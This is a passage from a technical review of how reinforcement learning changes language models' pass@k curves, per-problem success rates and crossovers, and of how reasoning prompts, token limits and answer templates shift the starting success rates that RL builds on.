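Both sides accepted that the plotted curves really cross. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether chance could explain the crossings. In a crossover, the RL model is ahead at some small k and behind at some larger k. Separate error bars at each k can't show that both are true, because the estimates at neighbouring values of k use the same responses and so rise and fall together.

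Yang instead calculated the difference between the two models on each problem, then repeatedly reweighted the problems at random to see how much the whole difference curve varied. This produces a band that should contain the entire true curve 95% of the time. A crossover counts as supported only if the band is entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger k.

Yang applied this test to nine public RL models, using 1,000 mathematics problems and limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens. Only one model passed, and only narrowly. None passed after a correction for the number of models tested. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models. The curves for all four visibly crossed, between k = 25 and k = 74, but three of the crossings could have been due to chance.

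A crossover may exist even when the test does not detect one. For ProRL, a 1.5B model with a 16,000-token limit, the test had only about a 21% chance of detecting a loss as small as the estimated one. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 8,000 problems. Adding problems helps much more than adding responses per problem, because the late losses come from a few problems in every hundred.

The token limit also changes the result. The table compares DeepScaleR, another 1.5B model, with its base model on the same 1,000 problems:

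| Token limit | Base responses cut off | RL responses cut off | RL lead at k = 1, in points | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 | Visible but unsupported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 | Supported |

More than half of the RL model's lead at 8,000 tokens disappears when the base model has enough tokens to finish its responses. The 8,000-token limit also hides the crossover, because it lowers the base model's score at every k. In programming, a 2,000-token limit instead cut off more of the RL models' responses than the base model's, and the RL models fell behind at every k.

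For a cleaner test, Yang assembled 1,060 competition problems, removed any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training set, and drew 128 responses per problem at a limit of about 32,000 tokens:

| RL model | RL lead at k = 1, in points | RL lead at k = 128, in points | Supported crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 | −2.0 | Yes, starting between k = 11 and 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 | −2.1 | Yes, starting between k = 12 and 63 |
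| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 5.3 | 0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 | −0.1 | No |

The token limit probably didn't cause the two 1.5B crossovers, because it still cut off more of the base model's responses, which made crossovers harder to find. AceReason-Nemotron-7B shows no loss, as in programming. With only two models of each size, and different training for each, the table can't show that size makes the difference.

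Yang also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four versions of GRPO and, separately, with SFT on reference solutions, then tested each model on 3,000 new problems. The GRPO models fell behind the base model at around k = 200. At k = 4,096, they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, while the SFT model solved 24 more. Only one of the four GRPO crossovers met the full criterion. The GRPO losses are small compared with the gain at k = 1, which was 23 points for the model whose crossover met the criterion.

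### Average gains at different starting rates

Sharpening suggests a simple rule for single problems: those the base model solves fairly often improve, and those it rarely solves get worse. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, looked for this pattern. They sampled 256 responses to each problem from a 1.5B mathematics model, grouped the problems by the number of correct responses, and measured the average change after GRPO. On the training problems the gains were:

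| Correct responses before RL, out of 256 | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1–4 | 0.6 |
| 17–64 | 24.7 |
| 65–128 | 36.6 |

From the log-odds formula, we would expect problems that start near zero to gain few percentage points, but the measured gains are even smaller. In the last row, a typical problem rises from about 38% to 74%. The same log-odds shift would add about 3.5 points to a problem at 1%, several times the measured 0.6.

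Kim and colleagues argue that hard problems produce few updates, and that updates on easier problems can make the rare correct solutions to hard ones even rarer. Of the test problems with one to four successes before RL, 16.7% had none afterwards.

Some of those losses would have happened without any training. If a problem's true success rate is 2 in 256 and stays there, a new set of 256 responses will contain no success about 13% of the time.

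### Regression toward the mean

This is an example of regression toward the mean. When we select problems for their unusually low or high scores, part of each score is usually luck, so the next scores tend to be closer to the average.

Suppose a model solves every problem 25% of the time, and RL changes nothing. If the model attempts each problem eight times before RL, it fails all eight attempts on about one problem in ten. In eight attempts after RL, it averages 25% on those problems, so they appear to have gained 25 points. Problems it solved four times before RL appear to have lost 25 points. Across all problems, chance alone produces a correlation of about −0.71 between the measured starting rate and the measured gain.

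If the same base responses determine both a problem's starting success rate and the baseline for its gain, problems with low starting rates appear to improve by chance and those with high rates appear to get worse. Differences between problems in real data weaken this effect but don't change its direction.

The solution is to draw two separate sets of responses from the base model, one to group the problems and the other to calculate the gain. In the example, the problems with no successes in the first set would have an average success rate of 25% both in the second set and after training, so their measured gain would be zero.

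Kim and colleagues used the same 256 responses to group problems by starting success rate and as the baseline for measuring gains. This hardly matters for their largest gains, because at a rate of 38% the typical sampling error is only 3 points. It does matter near zero, because the measured rate of a problem with no successes before RL can only stay the same or go up. An average gain of half a point among such problems is therefore not evidence of learning.

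The same noise makes it hard to tell which problems are difficult. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5B model on 1,023 MATH problems and found that it did improve on a group that Yulin Chen and colleagues had called unlearnable, at about a third of the rate for learnable problems. Chen and colleagues had used that label because RL hardly improved performance on these problems despite occasional successes.

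The group's membership was much less stable than its slow progress. From the same 292 hard problems and five training runs, one rule for combining the runs left 74 problems in the group and another left 228. With 32 attempts per problem, two evaluations of one unchanged model produced sets of hard problems with an overlap of 0.80, where 1 means identical sets. The overlap between separately trained models was 0.75, so resampling alone reproduces about 81% of the disagreement that might otherwise be attributed to training.

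Chakma and colleagues put the overlap at only 0.63 to 0.73 with the 8 to 16 attempts that many training systems use. They estimate that an overlap of 0.90 would take about 242 attempts. These figures depend on how many problems lie close to the 10% success-rate cutoff, so they would differ for other problem sets.

A problem's difficulty label also depends on which model attempts it. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) compared two models on 15,470 problems, sorting the problems by whether each model never, sometimes or always solved them. Nearly a third of the problems changed category from one model to the other. With only eight attempts per problem, some would also have changed category if the same model had tried them again.

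### Equal starting rates, different outcomes

Problems with the same starting success rate can change by very different amounts after RL, which average gains don't show. In Chen Yang's test, the base model solved two AIME 2024 problems 14 times each in 128 attempts. The RL-trained model, ProRL, solved one of them 105 times and the other 0 times.

Chance in the later attempts can't explain the gap between the two problems' final success rates. When Yang split the 128 responses to each problem into two halves of 64, ProRL had solved one problem 53 times in one half and 52 in the other, and had never solved the other problem. The starting rates are less certain, because 14 successes in 128 attempts could plausibly come from a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 17%. The two problems may therefore not have started at exactly the same rate. But if the starting rate alone determined the final rate,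 the final rate would have to rise from 0% to 82% within that narrow range.

Yang tested the same idea on all the problems at once. A single curve could explain the spread in ProRL's results only if its slope reached at least 5.9 somewhere, where one extra point of starting accuracy would add 5.9 points to the final rate. The best-fitting curve had a maximum slope of 2.8. The required slope also kept growing as the starting rates became more precise, as happens when the differences between problems are real. The test rejected a single curve for all 20 data sets in the study, which included programming tasks and several model families.

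Yang therefore describes RL as a kernel. In mathematics, a (Markov) kernel assigns each starting value a distribution of outcomes instead of a single outcome. A problem's starting success rate helps predict its final rate, but a wide range of final rates remains possible.

The spread also explains how RL can raise a model's average success rate but lower its pass@k at large k. Suppose two problems both start at a 1% success rate, which gives a pass@256 of about 92%. If RL raises one to 7% and lowers the other to zero, the average success rate rises from 1% to 3.5%, but the average pass@256 falls to 50%.

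### How a wrong answer takes over

Yang derives a formula that shows how equal starting rates could lead to such different results. It assumes that training rewards correct responses and also makes responses that were already likely even likelier. To do this, it raises each response's starting probability to a power a, multiplies the result by e^(1/β) if the response is correct, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. For a problem with starting rate p and final rate q, this gives

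log-odds(q) = a × log-odds(p) + h + 1/β.

If a = 1, then h = 0 and the formula reduces to the uniform shift from earlier. If a is above 1, h measures how concentrated the correct responses are compared with the wrong ones. To calculate h, one raises each correct response's share of all correct responses to the power a and adds up the results, then does the same for the wrong responses. Then h is the logarithm of the ratio of the correct total to the wrong total.

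With a = 2 and 1/β = 4, two problems that both start at p = 10% can end training with success rates of about 6% and 87%. On both, the correct responses are spread evenly over ten texts, so the correct total is 0.1. On the first problem, every wrong response is the same text, so the wrong total is 1 and h is −2.3. On the second, the wrong responses are spread evenly over 100 texts, so the wrong total is 0.01 and h is +2.3. A common wrong response takes some of the probability that training would otherwise move to the correct ones, whereas wrong responses spread over many texts lose probability.

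The ordinary KL penalty corresponds to a = 1, so this explanation works only if real training also favours likely responses in some other way. Yang's GRPO runs suggest that it does. Across 256 responses to each problem, the average number of different final answers fell from 18.2 to about 4 after GRPO, compared with 8.6 after SFT. GRPO also raised the share of the most common answer from 51% to 83–85%. This evidence is only indirect, because the formula concerns whole responses and different responses can share a final answer.

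Yang then counted "locked" problems, which the base model solved at least once and the RL model never solved. For both 1.5B models in the 32,000-token test, 33 of the 1,060 problems (3.1%) were locked. Only about a dozen problems went from no successes to at least one, and the difference between the two counts accounts for the 2-point deficit at k = 128.

Removing the 33 locked problems eliminates the crossover. At k = 128 this is true by definition, since removing every lost problem leaves only gains. Yang also removed the 33 hardest problems that the base model had solved, chosen without regard to the RL model's results, and the crossovers remained. This result is more informative because it shows that the losses did not fall evenly on the hardest problems.

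Some problems probably count as locked only by chance. The base model solved 27 problems exactly once in 128 attempts, and 16 of these were locked for DeepScaleR and 12 for ProRL. If the true success rates had stayed at 1 in 128, about 10 of the 27 would still have gone unsolved in a second set of 128 attempts. Chance is a much less likely explanation for other locked problems. In an earlier test at 16,000 tokens, ProRL had 22 locked problems, and 13 of them remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts each.

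Neither the token limit nor the answer checker caused the failures on locked problems. Over 99% of the responses finished with a readable answer, and Yang examined 4,224 responses and found no correct answer that the checker had missed. In the 32,000-token test, a single wrong answer made up 51% to 58% of the responses, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that were not locked. In half the cases, that answer was also the base model's most common wrong answer.

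Giving ProRL the beginning of a correct solution rarely helped. Yang tried this on nine persistently difficult problems, using correct solutions written by the base model. ProRL never reached the right answer when given the first 128 tokens, and it succeeded in 17% of attempts when given 4,096 tokens, nearly the whole solution. On one probability problem, it identified the crucial detail but then backtracked to its usual wrong answer.

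Most hard problems did better after RL. Yang plotted final log-odds against starting log-odds, where a uniform shift would give a slope of 1. When Yang allowed for different outcomes at the same starting rate, ProRL's results gave a slope of 0.84, so apart from the problems that locked, those with lower starting rates gained slightly more in log-odds on average. Fitting a single curve to the same results gave a slope of 1.81, which implies that problems below some starting rate get worse, but the locked problems pull that curve down at the low end.

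Outcomes also differ because a low success rate can come from one very hard step or from several moderately hard ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, give the example of a model that gets each of a problem's five independent steps right 30% of the time, and so solves the whole problem only 0.24% of the time. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem 16.8% of the time. A problem that starts at 0.24% because of a single obscure step would not benefit in the same way.

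Wang and colleagues tested this with invented algebra systems. They trained models with GRPO on single operations only and tested them on chains of two to five. Success on a chain correlated with the product of the success rates on its steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. Training also made the models worse at some operations, including single ones.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that such losses are sometimes unavoidable. Roughly, if different problems need different strategies and the model must divide its probability among those strategies, any update that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. If one strategy works best everywhere, the model can improve without lowering its success rate on any problem.

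### Do different RL runs improve the same problems?

The starting rate predicts little of how much a problem gains. The remaining variation might be specific to one training run, which would make it impossible to predict. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) tested this by comparing 18 training runs, eight starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Most of the trained models were public and came from different research groups. The main analysis used competition problems that the base model solved between 1 and 25 times in 256 attempts, so no problem had a starting success rate above about 10%.

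Duan split the runs from each base model into two halves and measured how well each problem's average gain in one half matched its average gain in the other. This gives an estimate of the noise ceiling, the highest correlation with the average gain that any predictor could be expected to reach. The ceiling was 0.89 for one base model and 0.90 for the other, so runs by different groups tend to improve success on the same problems.

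Part of this agreement arose because the runs shared a baseline. Each run's gain on a problem is its final success rate minus the same estimate of the starting rate, so if that estimate is too low by chance, all the runs appear to have improved on the problem. When the two sides of each comparison used separate base responses, the ceilings fell to 0.80 and 0.84, which are still high.

The agreement is between averages over several runs. In any one run, the shared component explains only 28% or 36% of the variation in gains, depending on the base model. Sampling noise explains another 5% or 7%, and most of the variation is specific to the run. The shared component also depends on the base model as well as the problem. On 152 problems that both base models could sometimes solve, the two models' average gains had a correlation of only 0.25.

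Duan then compared several predictors that one can measure before training. One of them uses a correct solution written by a larger model and finds the token to which the base model assigns the lowest probability. The table gives each predictor's rank correlation with the average gain:

| Predictor | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting success rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
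| Least likely token in a correct solution | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Success rate of a larger, 7B model | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| All predictors combined | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Noise ceiling on these problems | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The starting rate explains only about 4% and 10% of the predictable variation, calculated by squaring the correlations and dividing by the square of the ceiling. The test makes the starting rate look like a weaker predictor than it is, because all the problems started within a narrow range, between 0% and 10%, and because the shared base responses push the correlation downwards. Better measurements would probably raise these figures, but the larger model's success rate was still a better predictor on the same problems.

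For the DeepSeek base model, Duan also tested problems with higher starting rates:

| Starting rate | Problems | Correlation with gain | Correlation with final rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 156 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 10% to 50% | 192 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Above 50% | 543 | −0.79 | 0.90 |

The starting rate predicts the final rate in every row, as it did in the comparisons between models. It predicts the gain well only when it is above 50%, where a higher starting rate leaves less room for improvement.

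The gains of one existing RL model predicted those of a new run from the same base better than the best measurement of the base model itself. Their average correlation with the new run's gains was 0.52 or 0.34, compared with 0.36 or 0.17 for the base measurement. With separate base responses, the correlations were 0.37 compared with 0.28, and 0.28 compared with 0.16. This predictor is available only when someone has already trained the same base model with RL.

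### Finishing, reliability and reach

A low starting rate can also mean that the model runs out of tokens before it finishes. Suppose a model scores 10% on each of two problems. On the first, it finishes only 10% of its responses, but all of those are correct. On the second, it finishes every response and gets 10% right. Training that only shortens the responses could bring a large gain on the first problem and none on the second.

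Shan Yang, whose study of 20 released RL models came up in the first section, separates these effects by dividing each change in pass@1 into three parts:

- Finishing is the change that comes from completing more or fewer responses within the token limit.
- Reliability is the change in how often a completed response is correct.
- Reach is the score on problems that the base model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the base model's score on problems where the RL model did the same.

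Leaving reach aside, suppose the base model finishes 60% of its responses and gets 70% of those right, for a score of 42%. After RL, it finishes 90% and gets 75% of those right, for a score of 67.5%. Of the 25.5-point gain, finishing contributes 0.30 × 0.75, or 22.5 points, and reliability contributes 0.60 × 0.05, or 3 points. The split depends slightly on convention, because 1.5 of the points credited to finishing require both changes.

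At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, where the base models often ran out, finishing accounted for 82% of the change on physics and mathematics problems. At the limits the developers had used in training, the base model already finished at least 93% of its physics responses in 16 of the 20 cases. In those 16, reliability added 3.2 points on average and finishing added 0.2. In the other four, finishing added 7.8 points and reliability added 0.2.

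A model can become more reliable without learning new steps. Shan Yang examined 28 problems that the RL model got right more often than the base model for reasons other than the form of the answer. A language model identified 26 decisive steps in the correct solutions, and all 26 also appeared in the base model's responses. The base model often wrote down the right step but failed to carry it through.

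Reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four test sets, and some of that was luck. Of 121 problems that only the RL models had solved in eight attempts, the base models solved 87 when given 56 more attempts. Yang checked these and 23 others and found only five that the base model consistently got wrong because of physics errors.

However, reach excludes problems that the base model never solved if even one of its eight responses was unfinished. These problems account for about a tenth of the total gain where the base model usually finished within the training limit, and about a third where it often did not. With 64,000 tokens, the base models solved fewer than half of the excluded problems that the RL models got right, so a longer limit does not fully explain the difference. If the excluded problems counted as unsolved, reach would rise to 6.7 points for ProRL v2, which its developers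 trained with an 8,000-token limit. It would stay at about 2 points or less for the other models that Yang checked this way.

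## Why a reasoning prompt raises the starting success rate, and when it does not

A model's starting success rate can depend heavily on whether it writes out its reasoning before answering. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) gave two instruction-tuned models the same questions twice, once asking for step-by-step reasoning and once for the answer alone. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, solved 85% of GSM8K problems with reasoning and 9% without. It solved 66% of multi-step arithmetic expressions with reasoning and 0.4% without. If every expression had the average success rate, a GRPO group of 8 answers would contain both correct and incorrect ones about 96% of the time with reasoning and 3% of the time without.

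### What written steps add

These models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. A model that answers immediately has only one pass to compute the first token of its answer. If the problem takes more consecutive operations than the layers can perform, the model has to rely on a shortcut or a guess. Each token it writes before answering gives it another pass, and later passes can read what it has written. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) compares these tokens to a memory that the model updates.

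The same paper proves that a chain of steps adds little power if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input length, but adds more on inherently sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tested four arithmetic problems, three of them inherently sequential, and found that transformers could represent the solution to those three only with written steps. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with an unlimited number of steps can carry out any computation that a computer can. These results concern what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, which training may not find.

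Written steps also split one hard problem into several easier ones. A model has probably never seen a particular word problem with the same numbers, but it has seen many examples of each addition or division the problem requires.

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, tested whether the benefit of a reasoning prompt comes from planning a solution or from carrying it out. For mathematics problems, models wrote a plan in the form of a Python program, then answered straight from the plan, worked through it in writing, or passed it to Python. Most of the improvement over a direct answer came from working through the plan in writing. Running the plan in Python usually gave better results still, because Python makes no mistakes in executing a program.

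A model may not need all the reasoning text it writes. Mehrafarin and Konstas took the model's hidden states (the lists of numbers that its layers compute) from each point in its reasoning and inserted them one at a time into the direct-answer run. Some of these states made the model answer correctly. The researchers then used those states to adjust the direct-answer run once, just before the model began to answer. Over 25 tasks, this raised Llama's average accuracy from 46% to 85%, and the model wrote about 19 tokens. With ordinary reasoning, it reached 69% and wrote about 197 tokens.

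The 85% cannot be fairly compared with ordinary prompting, because the researchers used the known answers to choose the states. Each question also needed its own adjustment, and an adjustment averaged over a whole task gave no improvement. The model still wrote a few short steps when the answer required calculation, so the experiment suggests that much of a long chain is unnecessary, but not that the model can do without steps altogether.

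### When the steps go wrong

Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time (these numbers are invented). If it never corrects a mistake, it solves the problem 0.95^5, or about 77%, of the time. If a direct guess is right 20% of the time, reasoning adds about 57 percentage points.

The advantage disappears if the model gets each step right only about 72% of the time, or if the problem takes 32 steps instead of five. It also disappears if the model's direct answers are accurate enough. On a yes-or-no question that the model already answers correctly 80% of the time, the same five steps would lower its accuracy to 77%.

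Mehrafarin and Konstas report a similar pattern on puzzles about the order of three, five or seven objects. Reasoning added 23, 14 and 12 points, respectively, for Llama, and 12, 12 and 2 for Qwen2.5-7B. Errors have more chances to accumulate in longer puzzles, although these puzzles may also be harder in other ways.

When the task was to track objects that people kept swapping, Llama gained 30 points with three objects, 42 with five and 29 with seven, so the gain did not shrink steadily with more objects. Its direct answers were correct 33%, 16% and 16% of the time, close to random guessing, so even unreliable reasoning was a large improvement.

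### Reasoning more often versus reasoning better

The same prompt can lead to a reasoned response on one draw and an immediate answer on the next. For a single problem, the starting success rate is therefore a mixture:

p = s·p_R + (1 − s)·p_D,

where s is the share of responses that reason, p_R is the success rate of those responses, and p_D is the success rate of direct answers.

If p_R is 80%, p_D is 20% and the model reasons 30% of the time, p is 38%. A prompt that makes it reason 90% of the time raises p to 74%, even though the model is no better at reasoning or at answering directly. The increase in p equals the change in s multiplied by p_R − p_D. A reasoning prompt therefore helps most when reasoning makes a large difference and the model seldom reasons without being prompted.

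Many newer models reason without being asked, so a reasoning prompt adds less. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, added "Let's think step by step" to GSM8K problems. The prompt raised accuracy from 83.8% to 86.1% for Mathstral-7B, a mathematics model, and from 88.6% to 90.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The gain was larger for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which rose from 67.3% to 81.4%.

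Without the prompt, Llama sometimes answered first and explained afterwards. In one example, it began with a wrong answer, reached the right one in its explanation, and then returned to the wrong one. Reasoning that comes after the answer can't improve it, so these responses count as direct answers. On the same test, Sprague and colleagues measured Llama's accuracy at 85.4% with reasoning and 18.5% without. At those rates, switching about a fifth of the responses from answering directly to reasoning first would produce the whole 14-point gain.

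The formula can be misleading when applied to a whole test set, because a model that reasons only on hard problems may succeed less often when it reasons than when it doesn't, even if reasoning helps on every problem. A prompt may also change p_R, for instance by making the model check its work.

### "Direct" prompts that do not stop the reasoning

To measure the benefit of reasoning, one needs responses without it, and these are surprisingly hard to get. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested six models with their built-in thinking mode off or at its minimum. They then added an instruction to give the final answer without any reasoning. Another language model judged whether each response still contained reasoning, and its judgments agreed with those of human annotators 98.8% of the time. The table gives the share of responses that reasoned:

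| Answer format | Thinking mode off | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7% | 62.0% |

On the open-ended problems, the instruction lowered accuracy by about 15 points. This drop understates the benefit of reasoning, because most responses still reasoned. If p_R and p_D stayed the same while s fell from 99.7% to 62%, the gap between them would be about 40 points. This estimate is rough, because the accuracy figure leaves out one of the six models and the remaining reasoning may have been shorter and worse.

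The answer format can change how often a model reasons, even when the questions are the same. Lei and colleagues rewrote a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions in two other formats and gave all three versions to Qwen3-32B, with thinking off and no added instruction. The model reasoned in 87% of responses to the multiple-choice version, 37% when it only had to confirm or reject a proposed answer, and 90% when it had to produce the answer itself. By contrast, GPT-5.4 usually answered yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions without visible steps even when told to think step by step.

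Hybrid models, which have a thinking and a non-thinking mode, cause the same confusion. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B scored 63% on AIME 2024 in thinking mode and 24% in non-thinking mode. The model still wrote about 4,000 tokens per problem in non-thinking mode, compared with about 11,400 in thinking mode, so the 24% is the success rate of shorter reasoning, not of direct answers. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) similarly describes the non-thinking mode of such models as a softened form of thinking. RL can then raise s without improving either way of answering, because the model goes back to reasoning in non-thinking mode. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) attributes much of the gain from RL in that mode to this change.

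### Which tasks benefit

Sprague and colleagues collected 1,218 comparisons of reasoning and direct answers from 110 papers. Reasoning added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as following an algorithm, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, accuracy averaged 56.8% with reasoning and 56.1% without.

They found the same division when they tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 58.8% to 95.8% on GSM8K and from 35.2% to 73.3% on MATH, but only from 95.5% to 95.9% on PIQA, which tests everyday knowledge of the physical world. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the response. An equals sign is a crude marker of a mathematical question, because a model that reasons is more likely to write one.

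The 25 tasks in Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiment give a cleaner comparison, since their direct answers were only about one token long. Averaging their results by kind of task gives these approximate gains from reasoning, in points:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3 | 60 | 62 |
| Logic | 6 | 27 | 22 |
| Time and tracking changes | 6 | 26 | 38 |
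| Space and geometry | 2 | 21 | 19 |
| Language | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Causes, common sense and knowledge | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Newer models rarely answer without any reasoning, so researchers often compare more reasoning with less. *GIM* (2026) compared low and high thinking settings on a scale that estimates a model's ability from the difficulty of the questions it solves. High thinking raised the estimate by about 0.7 on puzzles, planning and spatial problems, but only by about 0.35 on geography, chemistry and biology. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026) tests models on information that changes over a long text. Thinking improved results most on questions that required combining several facts (15.4%), compared with 8.0% on counting questions, which involve tracking a single quantity.

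The gap between reasoning and direct answers may also have widened in the most capable models. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of the tasks that models can complete without written reasoning, based on how long the tasks take people. This length has grown about half as fast as the one in an earlier study by Kwa and colleagues, which doubled every 182 days when models were allowed to reason. Redwood attributes most of the improvement since GPT-4 to written reasoning. But Kwa and colleagues used software tasks and Redwood used different questions, so the choice of tasks may explain part of the difference.

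### Reasoning as an aid to memory

*Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning helps models recall single facts, even though this takes no calculation, and lets them reach correct answers that were otherwise practically out of reach. The study identifies two causes. The extra tokens give the model more computation regardless of their content, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve.

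*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) concludes that reasoning mainly helps the model recall facts it already has. It reaches this conclusion after considering two other explanations: that reasoning merely produces more varied guesses, and that it lets the model infer a fact it never stored.

Sprague and colleagues found that reasoning adds little on knowledge questions, but their knowledge tests were all multiple choice, so the model only had to recognize the right answer. Reasoning may help more when the model has to supply the answer itself.

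Models that already reason may not reason in the best way for recalling facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gave four such models an extra instruction to think step by step. For GPT-OSS-20B, this added 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of factual questions. On MATH, the same instruction lowered accuracy for three models.

### Tasks where reasoning adds nothing or hurts

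Both models that Mehrafarin and Konstas tested did worse with reasoning on two tasks. In one, the model is given a list of films a person liked and must choose another they would enjoy. Reasoning lowered accuracy on this task by 10 points for Llama and 6 for Qwen. In the other, the model must choose the one-letter change that makes the name of a film or band funny, and accuracy fell by 9 and 3 points. Neither task breaks down into steps that the model can check, so writing more gives it chances to abandon a good first answer.

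Thinking can also lower accuracy on tasks that depend on exact form. On character-level tasks such as recognizing palindromes, *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that it sometimes did so for Qwen3.6-27B and made practically no difference for Gemma4-31B. The models could already do most of these tasks almost perfectly, which left little to gain.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested how well five sizes of Qwen3 follow instructions about the form of a response. Thinking tended to help with instructions that apply to the whole response, such as those that require counting, and to hurt where one stray word or punctuation mark counts as a failure. However, the study grouped the instructions by whether thinking had helped, so this contrast is partly a result of the grouping. A better test would use new instructions and sort them into categories before measuring whether thinking helps.

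Reasoning in words may also be poorly suited to some images. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) found that reasoning had marginal or negative effects on tasks that mainly require perceiving what is in a picture.

In other cases, the written reasoning has little influence on the answer. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) tested six models on inferences from clinical information. A reasoning prompt raised average accuracy from 19.6% to 22.6%, but GPT-4o's accuracy did not change and that of OpenAI's o3 fell slightly. Many responses seemed to justify an answer the model had already chosen. The main test had only 40 items, so the differences between models may be due to chance.

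### Templates that lower the starting rate

A reasoning prompt can also fail because of its format. The model may continue the prompt instead of answering it, or give a correct answer in a form that the checker can't read. The mixture formula still applies, but p_R and p_D are then lower than the model's ability would allow.

Pushkin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worked examples from GSM8K in which the answer followed four hash marks, and a program graded the model's output by looking for a number in that position. Measured accuracy was 3.0% with one example and 81.1% with 16. When the researchers instead asked the model to restate its final answer, it scored 86.9% with one example and 84.5% with 16. The apparent gain of 78 points came from learning where to put the answer. RL with the first checker could produce a similar gain without improving the model's mathematics.

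The examples can also interfere with the reasoning. Mathstral solved 83.8% of the problems when given only the question, but at most 74.2% with worked examples from the dataset. When the examples were Mathstral's own solutions, accuracy was at least 81.6%, so the dataset's unfamiliar style probably caused most of the drop.

A template that suits one model can ruin another's score. Liu and colleagues checked whether six base models answered a question or merely continued the text. The R1-Zero template made the Llama and DeepSeek models answer more often, while the Qwen2.5 models always answered when given no template at all. For two Qwen2.5-Math models, the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks were:

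| Prompt | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen's step-by-step template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1-Zero template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

RL raised the 1.5B model's score to about 40 under each of the three prompts that Liu and colleagues used for training. With the R1-Zero template, this was a gain of 32 points. But the untrained model already scored 33.1 when given only the question, so about 25 of the 32 points restored accuracy that the template had taken away. With Qwen's template, about 9 of the 16 points gained were restored accuracy. The split is approximate, because the trained model may have solved different problems from those the untrained model solved without a template.

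Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, applied RL to ten base models and matched the prompt to each model's ability. The stronger models received a chat template with instructions to reason step by step and put the answer in a box. The weaker ones received only the question followed by "Let's think step by step", because the chat template led them to produce irrelevant or nonsensical text early in training and made the runs unstable.

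Some of the starting scores still look too low. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 65.5% of GSM8K problems, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B solved 88.2%. A model specialized in mathematics should not be so much worse at grade-school problems. After RL, the two scored 90.2% and 91.7%, so much of the specialized model's 25-point gain probably came from recovering ability it already had.

The choice of baseline can more than double the reported gain from RL. Zeng and colleagues measured 63.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 before RL and 80.2% after it, a gain of 16.6 points. Liu and colleagues, using a limit of 3,000 tokens, measured 50.6% for the same base model with a similar step-by-step template and 69.0% with no template. The gain to 80.2% would be 29.6 points from the first of these scores and 11.2 from the second.

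## Does a higher start from reasoning carry through training?

Changing the prompt can move a model's starting success rate by tens of points without changing its weights, so it can be used to test whether the rate itself drives what RL adds. Suppose two RL runs start from the same weights, one at 40% and the other at 75% because of a better prompt. If a high starting rate makes training more productive, the second run should stay ahead. If the better prompt only brings out ability that RL would have brought out anyway, both runs should finish at about the same level, so the second gains less. Liu and colleagues' results suggest the second outcome, since their three runs started between 8% and 33% and all ended near 40%.

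### Two tokens that raise accuracy as much as RL

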